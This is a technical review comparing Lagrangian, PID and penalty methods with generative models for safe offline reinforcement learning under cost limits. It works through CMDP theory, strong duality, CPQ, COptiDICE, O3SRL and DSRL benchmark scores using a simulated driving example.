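# Lagrangian and Penalty Methods versus Generative Models in Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning

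## Learning from recorded data under a cost limit

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act, usually by trial and error. In safe offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings of earlier behaviour, some of it good and some of it dangerous. Its goal is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a second quantity, cost, under a limit. This is useful in driving, for example, because testing a half-trained program on public roads is dangerous, while logs of past driving are easy to obtain.

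Researchers approach the problem in two main ways. Some methods train the agent to maximise reward minus a penalty for cost. Others train a generative model, the kind better known for producing text and images, to reproduce the recorded behaviour, and steer its output towards the safe part of that behaviour. Both start from the same formal problem, and both must cope with recordings that never cover everything an agent might try.

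### The formal problem

For example, a simulated car might earn reward for speed and incur one unit of cost for each time step outside its lane, with a cost limit of 10. An episode, meaning one run from start to finish, lasts 200 steps, the same length as in CarRun, a small task in the benchmark from *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024).

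The state is what the agent can observe at a given step, such as the car's position, heading and speed. The action is what the agent does next, which here means steering and throttle. CarRun encodes the state as seven numbers and the action as two. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that assigns a probability to every action $a$ in every state $s$. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory $\tau$, the full list of states, actions, rewards and costs. The sum of the rewards is $R(\tau)$, and the sum of the costs is $C(\tau)$. If the car spends 14 of its 200 steps outside the lane, $C(\tau) = 14$.

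A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, puts these pieces together. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a cost function that is never negative, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The task is then

$$\text{maximise } J_R(\pi) \quad \text{over all policies } \pi \text{ with} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \kappa .$$

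Here $J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(\tau)]$ is the policy's expected total reward, and $J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C(\tau)]$ is its expected total cost. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the trajectories the policy might produce, and $\kappa$ is the cost limit, which papers also call the threshold or the budget. Keeping cost separate from reward lets someone specify how many lane departures are acceptable without deciding in advance how much speed each one is worth.

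*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) calls the CMDP one of the most widely adopted frameworks for safe reinforcement learning, and both families of methods use it. One variation, in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sets separate limits for different parts of an episode, so the limit can change over time.

In the offline version, the agent has a dataset of trajectories but no access to the road. The behaviour policy is whatever drove the car when the data were collected. It is usually unknown and often a mixture of several drivers of very different quality.

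### Value functions and the cost critic

To choose between braking and accelerating, it helps to know what each is likely to lead to. A value function supplies that. The reward value of a state is the reward an agent can expect from there onwards if it follows a given policy. The cost value is the same thing for cost, and Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, write it as

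$$V_c^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} c(s_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The related function $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. A cost critic is a learned approximation of this function, nearly always a neural network. For a car approaching a bend, a good cost critic might output 6 for holding the throttle and 1 for braking.

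The critic learns from single recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, the cost incurred and the next state $s'$. The training target is that cost plus $\gamma Q_c(s', a')$, where $a'$ is the action the policy would take in $s'$. So one step of cost comes from the recording and the rest from the critic's current estimate. Over many passes through the data, the cost of a lane departure raises the critic's estimates for the states that led to it.

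The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, keeps long sums finite by shrinking distant costs, and this also changes the scale of the total. Ten departures spread evenly over 200 steps make a total cost of 10, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ their discounted sum at the start of the episode is only about 4.3. The benchmark counts the undiscounted total, so a method that trains on discounted cost has to convert the limit to a discounted one, or it will enforce the wrong limit.

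### Distribution shift

Suppose every recorded driver braked before the bend, so the data contain no example of taking it at full throttle. The critic will still output an estimate for full throttle, because a neural network gives an output for any input, but nothing in the data keeps that estimate accurate. Policy training makes this worse because it searches for actions with attractive estimates, and so tends to find actions that look better than they are because of errors in the critic. Keswani and colleagues describe this effect for a critic of future violations, where taking the minimum over all possible actions, including unrecorded ones, leads to underestimates of the hazard. The training target then carries the error into the estimates for earlier states.

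An agent that could still practise would take the bend too fast, leave the lane and correct its estimate, but an offline agent has only the recorded data. Distribution shift is the mismatch between the states and actions in that data and those the trained policy encounters. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) uses the term extrapolation error for the unreliable value estimates that result when a policy picks actions outside the data. States shift as well as actions, because a small steering error puts the car slightly off any recorded line. The next decision then rests on less data, and the errors can build on each other.

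Distribution shift causes problems in all offline learning, but it is especially harmful when there is a cost limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Reward estimates only have to rank policies correctly, whereas cost estimates have to be accurate in absolute terms because they are compared with a fixed limit. If every reward estimate is too high by 5, the best policy still ranks first. But if every cost estimate is too low by 3, a policy with a true cost of 12 appears to cost 9, and the agent accepts it under a limit of 10. If every cost estimate is too high by 3, a policy with a true cost of 8 appears to cost 11, and the car slows down unnecessarily. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because extrapolation errors are larger for unfamiliar actions and can therefore change the ranking of rewards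 too.

The usual defence is to keep the policy near the data. Keswani and colleagues write this as a second constraint, $D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon$, where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $D$ measures how far the new policy departs from it. The agent must then maximise reward, stay within the cost limit and stay near the data, and these aims conflict. For example, the fastest safe line through the bend may be one that no recorded driver took.

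### Copying the recordings

The simplest way to stay near the data is to imitate it with behaviour cloning, which uses no critic. It fits a policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible in the states where they were taken. Cloning the whole dataset, which the benchmark calls BC-All, roughly reproduces the average behaviour in the data, including its flaws.

Before cloning, BC-Safe discards every trajectory whose total cost exceeds the limit. The share that remains varies widely between tasks. At a limit of 10, Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, found that 46.2% of trajectories were within the limit on CarRun (about 300 of 651) and 11.4% on CarCircle (about 165 of 1,450).

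The method is crude but a serious baseline. Haroon and Fleming measured BC-Safe's average cost on fifteen tasks and found it within the limit on twelve. It exceeded the limit on the other three even though their training sets contained no unsafe trajectories. On PointCircle2 the clone's cost was 44.2 against a limit of 25, and on Swimmer it was 36.8 against 20. Haroon and Fleming attribute such failures partly to recorded trajectories that only just kept within the limit, and partly to cloning error. Luck probably also plays a part on some tasks. In their benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues point out that where the layout of obstacles is random, some recorded runs combine high reward with low cost merely because the agent started with a clear path to its goal. A filter on total cost cannot distinguish those runs from careful ones.

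BC-Safe also wastes information. Suppose one driver is fast on the straights but leaves the lane in every bend, and another is slow everywhere but stays in the lane. BC-Safe discards all of the first driver's data. A better policy would combine the first driver's straights with the second driver's bends, which researchers call stitching. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it can combine data in this way or stay within the cost limit where BC-Safe fails to.

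### Two ways to do better than copying

Multiplier methods, often called Lagrangian or primal-dual methods, weight cost by a multiplier and subtract it from reward. If cutting a corner gains the car 0.3 extra reward but incurs one unit of cost for a step outside the lane, the shortcut is worth taking with a multiplier of 0.1 but not with 0.5. These methods learn the multiplier along with the policy, raising it while the policy's estimated cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the estimate falls below the limit. Nobody has to choose the multiplier by hand, but an inaccurate cost estimate can lead to the wrong one. Penalty methods are similar, but they lower the value of costly or unfamiliar actions by a set rule and do not learn a multiplier for the limit.

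A generative method learns what the recorded behaviour looks like, either as a distribution of actions for each state or as a distribution of whole trajectories, and produces new samples from it. Samples from a well-trained model resemble the data, which gives some protection against distribution shift. The method must also draw its samples from the safe and fast part of the data. A transformer can take the desired totals as input. If the car has used 4 of its 10 units, the model receives a cost-to-go of 6, along with a reward-to-go, and outputs an action that fits those totals in the recordings. A diffusion model builds an action or a trajectory by removing noise in many small steps, and guidance pushes each step towards lower cost or higher reward. The two families sometimes overlap. For example, the policy of Keswani and colleagues is a generative model that learns partly from critics.

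### The benchmark and its scores

Most of the evidence on either family of methods comes from DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues released with their benchmark. It has 38 simulated tasks and 75,207 recorded trajectories. The trajectories came from agents trained under a range of cost limits and, in the driving tasks, from driver models of varying aggressiveness. Each recorded step includes both a reward and a cost.

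| Suite | Tasks | Content | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium, navigation | 16 | Goal, Button, Push and Circle tasks for a point robot and a car, at two difficulty levels | 40,310 |
| SafetyGymnasium, velocity | 5 | Walking, running or swimming robots under a speed limit | 11,399 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | Run and Circle tasks for a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant" | 14,498 |
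| MetaDrive | 9 | Driving in traffic, with costs for collisions, leaving the road and speeding | 9,000 |

The tasks differ in ways that affect safety. BulletSafetyGym episodes last 100 to 500 steps, while those in most other tasks can run to 1,000, which gives errors more time to accumulate. The velocity tasks are largely deterministic, whereas the Goal, Button and Push tasks start from random layouts.

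Raw totals mean little across such different tasks, so DSRL normalises them. For a policy with average total reward $R_\pi$ and average total cost $C_\pi$,

$$\text{normalised reward} = \frac{R_\pi - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad \text{normalised cost} = \frac{C_\pi}{\kappa},$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest total rewards observed for the task. (A small constant goes into the cost formula when the limit is zero.) Suppose the worst recorded run of the example car earned 100 and the best earned 600. A policy that averages 450 in reward and 8 in cost has a normalised reward of $(450 - 100)/(600 - 100) = 0.70$ and a normalised cost of $8/10 = 0.8$. Benchmarks call a policy safe when its normalised cost is at most 1, so this one passes. At an average cost of 12 it would score 1.2 and fail.

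Both scores need careful interpretation. The run that earned 600 may have spent half its time outside the lane, in which case no safe policy can get near a normalised reward of 1. Normalised cost depends on the limit it is divided by. Liu and colleagues used limits of 20, 40 and 80 for SafetyGymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other suites. Keswani and colleagues used 10 for SafetyGymnasium and 5 elsewhere, which is a much harder test, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

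Averaging can also hide violations of individual cost limits. Each of Liu and colleagues' benchmark scores is a mean over 180 episodes, twenty for each combination of three limits and three training runs. A method with average costs of 16, 16 and 20 at limits of 10, 20 and 40 has normalised costs of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.5, which average 0.97. The table would list it as safe, although it exceeded the strictest limit by 60%.

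The same thing happens within a single limit, here because the CMDP itself constrains only the average cost. If the car drives twenty episodes, sixteen with a cost of 2 and four with a cost of 40, the average is 9.6. The policy is safe by the definition, yet one episode in five had a cost four times the limit. This is common in practice. Pooling episodes from their fifteen tasks, Haroon and Fleming put the chance that a single episode exceeds the limit at 0.243 for BC-Safe and 0.627 for cloning all the data. Part of the 0.243 comes from the three tasks where BC-Safe also exceeds the limit on average.

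Some researchers therefore train for a stricter goal. They estimate the feasible region, the set of states from which some policy can avoid every future violation, and try to keep the agent inside it. Keswani and colleagues do this, but they state that their DSRL results establish safety only on average, because that is what the benchmark's criterion covers.

Four measures matter for choosing between the families. The first is violations, meaning on how many tasks a method's normalised cost exceeds 1, and by how much. The second is reward, which should be compared only among policies that keep the limit, since the car can always go faster by leaving its lane more often. Liu and colleagues also rank safety above reward in the benchmark paper. The third is how many settings need tuning for each task, together with the computing time for training and for choosing each action. The fourth is performance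 under cost limits not used in training. An operator might want a limit of 10 in the rain and 20 on a dry road, and of the methods Liu and colleagues tested for the benchmark, all but the transformer needed training from scratch for each new limit.

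## The case for multipliers and penalties

The simplest way to make an agent avoid cost is to subtract a fixed penalty from its reward for each unit of cost, but the right penalty is hard to choose. At 0.2 per step outside the lane, the example car might average 14 such steps per episode, and at 0.5 it might average 3, but nobody can tell in advance which penalty would produce an average of 10. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, point out that tuning such weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself. With a multiplier method, the designer sets the cost limit and training finds the penalty. Researchers have also developed theory about when this search ends at the best safe policy.

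### The price of a unit of cost

A multiplier method first folds the limit into the objective. For a policy $\pi$ and a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - \kappa\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda\kappa$ is constant, so maximising $L$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$, and any existing learner can do it.

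Now take any policy within the limit. Its $J_C - \kappa$ is zero or negative, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. The highest Lagrangian over all policies, $d(\lambda)$, is therefore never below the best reward a safe policy can earn. Each multiplier gives one such upper bound, and the dual problem is to find the lowest:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} d(\lambda) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_{\pi}\, L(\pi,\lambda).$$

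The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $\kappa - J_C(\pi)$. If the policy costs too much, the slope is negative and a higher multiplier lowers $L$. If the policy has cost to spare, a lower multiplier does. Moving $\lambda$ a small step $\eta$ against the slope, and never below zero, gives the dual update:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - \kappa)\big),$$

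where $\hat{J}_C$ is the current estimate of the policy's cost.

With a cost limit of 10, a step size of 0.05 and a multiplier that starts at 0, a first cost estimate of 14 raises the multiplier to $0.05 \times (14 - 10) = 0.2$. The next estimates, 12 and 10.5, raise it to 0.3 and then 0.325. The earlier shortcut, which gains the car 0.3 in reward for one unit of cost, is worth taking when the multiplier is 0.2, makes no difference at 0.3 and is a net loss at 0.325. If the estimate then drops to 9, the multiplier falls to 0.275. The multiplier stops changing only when the estimated cost equals the limit, or when the multiplier is zero and the cost is below the limit.

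An operator can use the multiplier's resting value to judge how much a tighter limit would reduce the best safe reward. Suppose the resting value is 0.325 and the upper bound there equals the best safe reward. Raising the limit from 10 to 11 can then add at most 0.325 to that reward, and lowering it to 9 reduces the reward by at least 0.325.

In practice, critics supply the estimates. *SGPC* (2026) describes the usual actor-critic method, which trains a reward critic and a cost critic, adjusts the policy to increase $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$, updates $\lambda$, and repeats.

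### When the search ends at the best policy

In many optimisation problems, the lowest upper bound that multipliers can give lies above the best value that respects the constraint. The difference is the duality gap, and when it is above zero, adding the constraint to the objective with a multiplier cannot recover the best solution. Paternain and colleagues proved that constrained reinforcement learning has a duality gap of zero, a property called strong duality, even though expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. They assume bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy that stays strictly inside the limit (Slater's condition).

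Their proof describes a policy by how often it visits each pair of state and action:

$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\big(p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2\,p_2(s,a) + \dots\big),$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. The set of achievable frequencies is convex, so for any two policies there is a third whose frequencies lie exactly halfway between theirs. Suppose a cautious driver earns 300 at a cost of 4 and a fast one earns 500 at a cost of 16. Some policy then earns 400 at a cost of 10. So a graph of the best reward against the limit has no dents, and for every limit inside the achievable range there is a price at which the Lagrangian bound touches the graph.

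A small duality gap can remain when the policy is a neural network. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting error in the visit frequencies by $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how closely the network can match an arbitrary policy. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $100\epsilon$. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) extended the zero-gap result to policies that always take the same action in a given state. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that a constrained problem is no harder than an unconstrained one, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the right multipliers.

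*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows, however, that strong duality can fail when a policy must satisfy the constraint under every transition function in a set. An offline agent never knows the transition function exactly, so a designer who wants protection against that uncertainty may be unable to rely on strong duality.

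Even the optimal multiplier may not identify the right policy. If the two drivers above and their mixtures are the only options, the optimal multiplier is $200/12 \approx 16.7$. At that value, both drivers and every mixture have a Lagrangian of 400, so a learner may return the fast driver, whose cost is 16. The fast driver has the higher Lagrangian when the multiplier is slightly smaller, and the cautious driver does when it is slightly larger. Several guarantees for multiplier methods therefore apply to an average over all the policies seen in training, although practitioners usually keep only the last policy.

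### Oscillation and PID control

Even when the cost responds smoothly to the multiplier, the dual update tends to overshoot. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising until the cost falls to the limit. The multiplier is then at its highest, so the cost keeps falling. The multiplier drops only while the cost is below the limit, and it tends to drop so far that the cost exceeds the limit again.

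Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The dual update is integral control, a correction in proportion to accumulated error, and a badly tuned integral controller swings in just this way. They saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the tasks they tried in Safety Gym, the forerunner of SafetyGymnasium. Their remedy adds a proportional term for the current violation and a derivative term for a rising cost, hence "PID":

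$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta = \hat{J}_C - \kappa$ is the current violation, $I$ is the running sum of violations (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost fell. When $K_P = K_D = 0$, this is essentially the ordinary update.

For the earlier estimates of 14, 12, 10.5 and 9, with $K_I = 0.05$, the integral term alone gives multipliers of 0.2, 0.3, 0.325 and 0.275. Adding a proportional term with $K_P = 0.05$ gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.225, so the multiplier is high while the violation is large and starts falling before the cost drops to the limit. If the cost rises from 7 to 9 under a limit of 10, a derivative term with $K_D = 0.1$ adds 0.2 to the multiplier before any violation.

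On a task with a four-legged robot, the proportional term damped the oscillations at four cost limits while reward stayed good. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed them, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and reward was lower. Multiplying all rewards by 10 also multiplies the correct $\lambda$ by 10, which upsets the tuning. To address this, Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, and learning then looked nearly the same across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

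*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) updates the multiplier with a controller that estimates the disturbances acting on the cost and compensates for them. The classic and PID updates are special cases of this method.

However, Stooke and colleagues' agents ran new episodes at every update and measured the cost of those episodes. An offline agent can only estimate its cost, and no controller can correct an error in that estimate.

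### Adding a multiplier to an offline learner

Several multiplier and penalty methods for offline data appeared in 2021 and 2022, and later papers still use them as baselines. The most direct combine an existing offline learner with a multiplier. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built two of these for comparison with their own method. BCQ-Lag starts from BCQ, an offline learner that keeps its actions close to the recorded ones, and works as follows:

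1. Fit a generative model to the recorded actions, so that it can propose plausible actions in any state.
2. Train a reward critic and a cost critic on the recorded steps.
3. Adjust the proposed actions slightly, within a narrow range, to raise $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$.
4. Raise or lower $\lambda$ according to the estimated cost, and return to step 2.

BEAR-Lag replaces the generative proposals with a penalty on the statistical distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. This penalty has its own multiplier. Xu and colleagues found that the two multipliers rose alternately, each in response to its own constraint, until reward had little influence on the policy. BCQ-Lag did better, but its learning curves still zigzagged. The versions Liu and colleagues built for the DSRL benchmark use PID multipliers.

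Xu and colleagues also object to the design itself. If half the drivers in a dataset were reckless, a policy that matches the data will be reckless about half the time, so it cannot both stay near the data and meet a strict safety limit. Dropping the reckless half, as BC-Safe does, removes the conflict but wastes useful data. This objection is strongest against methods that reproduce how often each action occurs in the data. A method that only avoids actions nobody took can still choose the careful drivers' action every time.

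### Treating unfamiliar actions as costly

CPQ (constraints penalised Q-learning), which Xu and colleagues proposed instead, is a penalty method with no multiplier for the limit. Its central idea is to treat actions that the data do not cover as if they were dangerous.

First, CPQ has to recognise unfamiliar actions. It trains a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses each recorded action into a short code. Familiar actions have codes close to a standard bell curve, and CPQ counts an action as unfamiliar when its code lies further away than a threshold $d$. The cost critic then trains on

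$$\min_{Q_c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_c - \text{target})^2\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

where $\nu$ covers the unfamiliar actions that the current policy proposes. The first term is the usual fit to recorded costs. The second pushes up the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, and CPQ adjusts $\alpha$ automatically until those estimates exceed 1.5 times the limit.

Next, the reward critic ignores future reward that depends on an unsafe action. Its target is

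$$r + \gamma\,\mathbb{1}\big[Q_c(s',a') \le \kappa\big]\,Q_r(s',a'),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Finally, the policy maximises $Q_r$ multiplied by the same indicator. Suppose full throttle into the bend has an estimated reward of 40 and braking has 25. No recorded driver tried full throttle, so CPQ has raised its estimated cost to 15. Under a limit of 10 its reward counts as zero, and the car brakes.

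Xu and colleagues dropped the multiplier because an ordinary dual update worked poorly with the inflated cost critic. The inflation had spread to familiar actions near the edge of the data, so the critic's estimates no longer measured true cost. A yes-or-no test tolerates that distortion better than a multiplier does. But the test scores unsafe actions as zero, which is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, as the derivation assumes. And if every action in a state fails the test, they all score zero and the policy can't learn which is least bad.

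CPQ's theory shows that a large enough $\alpha$ raises the estimated cost of every unfamiliar action above the limit. It also bounds how much reward CPQ loses relative to the best safe policy, but the bound contains the factor $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is almost four million at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the experiments are more informative. Xu and colleagues mixed equal amounts of data from a safe and an unsafe policy on three simulated walking and running robots, with motor torque as the cost. CPQ stayed within the cost limit and earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag. Its cost was sometimes well under the limit because the autoencoder misclassified some familiar actions as unfamiliar.

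### Reweighting the recorded data

An ordinary critic needs a value for whatever action the policy would take next, recorded or not. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by directly optimising visit frequencies, the same quantities that appear in the strong duality proof. It looks for a weight $w(s,a)$ for each recorded step, equal to how often the best safe policy would take that step divided by how often it occurs in the data. It maximises expected reward minus $\alpha$ times a measure of how far the new frequencies depart from the recorded ones. One constraint keeps cost within the limit. Another, the flow constraint, requires the car to enter each state as often as it leaves it, so that the frequencies could come from a real policy.

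The cost constraint has the multiplier $\lambda$, and the flow constraint has a multiplier $\nu(s)$ for each state, which behaves like a value function. This problem is convex, and the best weights have a formula:

$$w^*(s,a) = \max\Big(0,\,(f')^{-1}\big(e(s,a)/\alpha\big)\Big), \qquad e = r - \lambda c + \gamma\,\nu(s') - \nu(s),$$

where $\nu(s')$ stands for its average over possible next states and $f$ is the function that measures departure from the data. With $f(x) = (x-1)^2/2$, for example, the weight is $\max(0,\, 1 + e/\alpha)$. Take a step outside the lane with reward 0.8 and cost 1, and let $\nu = 20$ before and after it, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the advantage $e$ is 0.1 and the weight is 1.5, so the step counts for more than it did in the data. At $\lambda = 1.2$, $e$ is $-0.6$ and the weight is zero, which removes the step. The multiplier rises or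 falls according to the weighted average cost of the recorded steps.

This replaces three intertwined training problems (policy, critic and multiplier) with a single minimisation. But the weighted cost is still estimated from limited data, and the first version of the method often exceeded the limit. Lee and colleagues therefore constrain an upper bound on the cost. They calculate the highest cost that could result from shifting probability between recorded samples, without moving more than a set distance from the real data, and require that cost to stay within the limit.

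The tests used 10,000 randomly generated problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the policy that collected the data had a cost of 0.11, only the version with the upper bound generally met the limit. That version gave up some reward when data were scarce.

The last step turns the weights into a policy by cloning the recorded actions, with each action counted according to its weight. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) shows that this step can fail even in a problem with only two states and two actions. In that problem, the weights lead to the best policy given unlimited data, but weighted cloning from a finite sample returns a worse policy with a probability that does not shrink as the sample grows.

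### What offline guarantees assume

The strong duality theorem says nothing about learning from limited data. For that, theorists need a measure of how well a dataset covers a policy, and a common one is the concentrability coefficient,

$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a}\; \frac{\mu^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_D(s,a)},$$

where $\mu^{\pi}$ is how often the policy visits each state and action and $\mu_D$ is how often the data do. If the policy takes a certain line through the bend 2% of the time and the recorded drivers did so 0.1% of the time, the coefficient is at least 20. If no driver ever could have taken that line, it is infinite. Full coverage means a bounded coefficient for every policy the learner might consider. Partial coverage requires it only for the best safe policy, which is far more realistic.

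A cost limit makes partial coverage harder to work with. Without a limit, a learner can assume the worst about poorly covered policies and avoid them. A multiplier method must also estimate the cost of each policy it passes through in training, because it uses that estimate to update the multiplier. Ko and colleagues explain that these intermediate policies may fall outside the data, which makes the updates unreliable, so the method again needs nearly full coverage.

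*A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a guarantee under the stronger assumption. It also shows that aiming at a slightly stricter limit can produce a nearly optimal policy that meets the real limit exactly. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) needs only partial coverage, but assumes an environment that is linear in known features. Ko and colleagues obtained a partial-coverage guarantee for general function classes with an efficient algorithm, PDOCRL. Its reward shortfall and excess cost both scale as $C^*/\sqrt{n}$, where $C^*$ bounds the coefficient of the best safe policy and $n$ is the number of recorded steps. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data, as does keeping the error the same when $C^*$ doubles.

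The conditions remain demanding. The designer must know $C^*$, and the critic must be able to represent the values of every policy considered. Slater's condition must also hold with a known margin $\varphi$. If per-step rewards and costs range from 0 to 1, the optimal multiplier is then at most $1/\varphi$.

PDOCRL kept its average normalised cost below 1 on all eight Bullet tasks. However, its reward averaged 0.30, compared with 0.52 for BC-Safe, and was 0.10 or less on four tasks, so those four policies were of little use.

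### Choosing the multiplier with a bandit

The strongest recent defence of multipliers came in October 2025 from Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, O3SRL, treats training as a game. One player is an ordinary offline learner that picks a policy to raise the Lagrangian. The other picks the multiplier to lower it, using an online optimisation rule whose average result approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Each round of the version with a discrete set of multipliers has three steps:

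1. Relabel the recorded rewards as $r' = r - \lambda\,(c - (1-\gamma)\kappa)$. With a limit of 10 and $\gamma = 0.99$, each step has an allowance of 0.1, so a step without cost earns a rebate of $0.1\lambda$ and a step with one unit of cost pays $0.9\lambda$.
2. Train the offline learner on the relabelled data and obtain an estimate $\tilde{V}$ of its policy's value.
3. Update the probability of the multiplier just used, and draw the next one from the new probabilities.

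The third step uses EXP3, an algorithm for multi-armed bandits, which are problems of repeated choice among a few options, or "arms", with uncertain payoffs. Here, each arm is one multiplier. EXP3 multiplies the probability $P$ of the arm just used by $\exp(-\eta \tilde{V}/P)$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a policy has a reward value of 50 and its cost is 4 above the limit. Its Lagrangian is 50 with a multiplier of 0 and 30 with a multiplier of 5, so the higher multiplier gains probability over many rounds. If the cost is 4 below the limit, the Lagrangian is 50 with a multiplier of 0 and 70 with a multiplier of 5, so the lower multiplier gains probability.

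Chemingui and colleagues prove that the average policy and average multiplier approach a solution of the game. The error is of order

$$\epsilon_{\text{offline}}(n) + \sqrt{K/T} + 1/K,$$

for $K$ arms and $T$ rounds, where the first term is the error of the offline learner itself. The version they tested departs from the theorem in two ways. It makes only ten training updates per round instead of training to convergence, and it keeps the last policy instead of the average. The bound would also be weak for the settings they used. In the proof the last term is $1/(K(1-\gamma))$, which for five arms and $\gamma = 0.99$ is 20, a fifth of the largest possible discounted reward if each step earns at most 1.

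One advantage of O3SRL is that it has no separate procedure for evaluating a policy's cost offline, a step that can compound errors. Chemingui and colleagues count four such evaluations per round in a similar 2019 method by Le, Voloshin and Yue. But O3SRL still has to estimate cost from recorded data, because its bandit depends on $\tilde{V}$, an estimate that combines reward and cost. The theorem assumes that this estimate is correct on average, but value estimates from offline data often are not.

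The results are still good. The table gives average scores on the Bullet tasks at a limit of 5, along with the safe competitor that earned the highest reward on each task. CDT is a transformer that takes the limit as an input, FISOR is a diffusion method designed to avoid all violations, CCAC conditions its critics on the limit, and CAPS switches between several pre-trained policies.

| Task | O3SRL reward | O3SRL normalised cost | Best other safe method and its reward |
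|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.25 | 0.00 | CCAC, 0.31 |
| CarRun | 0.96 | 0.02 | CDT, 0.99 |
| DroneRun | 0.32 | 0.68 | CDT, 0.58 |
| AntRun | 0.33 | 0.14 | FISOR, 0.43 |
| BallCircle | 0.62 | 0.06 | CAPS, 0.33 |
| CarCircle | 0.66 | 0.11 | CPQ, 0.71 |
| DroneCircle | 0.49 | 0.23 | FISOR, 0.48 |
| AntCircle | 0.48 | 0.00 | CCAC, 0.49 |

O3SRL was the only one of the nine methods with a safe average on all eight tasks. CAPS and FISOR came next with six each. O3SRL had the highest reward among safe methods on two tasks and was close behind on most of the others, and no other method matched it on all eight. It was also safe on six of seven further tasks from SafetyGymnasium, at a limit of 10.

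At least one of the averages includes a run that exceeded the cost limit. On DroneRun, the mean normalised cost was 0.68, with a standard deviation of 1.18 over three training runs. A spread that wide around so low a mean implies that one run had a cost of about twice the limit and the other two had almost none.

Most of the costs are also surprisingly low. A method with a correctly set multiplier should use its full cost limit wherever more cost would bring more reward, as it would on some of these tasks. On BallCircle, reward rose from 0.62 to 0.76 when Chemingui and colleagues raised the limit to 40, yet at a limit of 5 the policy incurred only 6% of the allowed cost. The method was safe there partly because it penalized cost too heavily.

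The maximum multiplier also matters. If leaving the lane earns 3 units of reward per unit of cost, no multiplier up to 2 will discourage it. Chemingui and colleagues argue that any positive cap will do, because a solution with one positive multiplier remains a solution with the multiplier set to 1, but this does not hold in general. In their own tests, lowering the cap from 5 to 2 raised normalised cost from 0.23 to 13.32 on DroneCircle and from 0.11 to 8.07 on CarCircle. A cap of 10 brought cost to zero on both tasks but also lowered reward.

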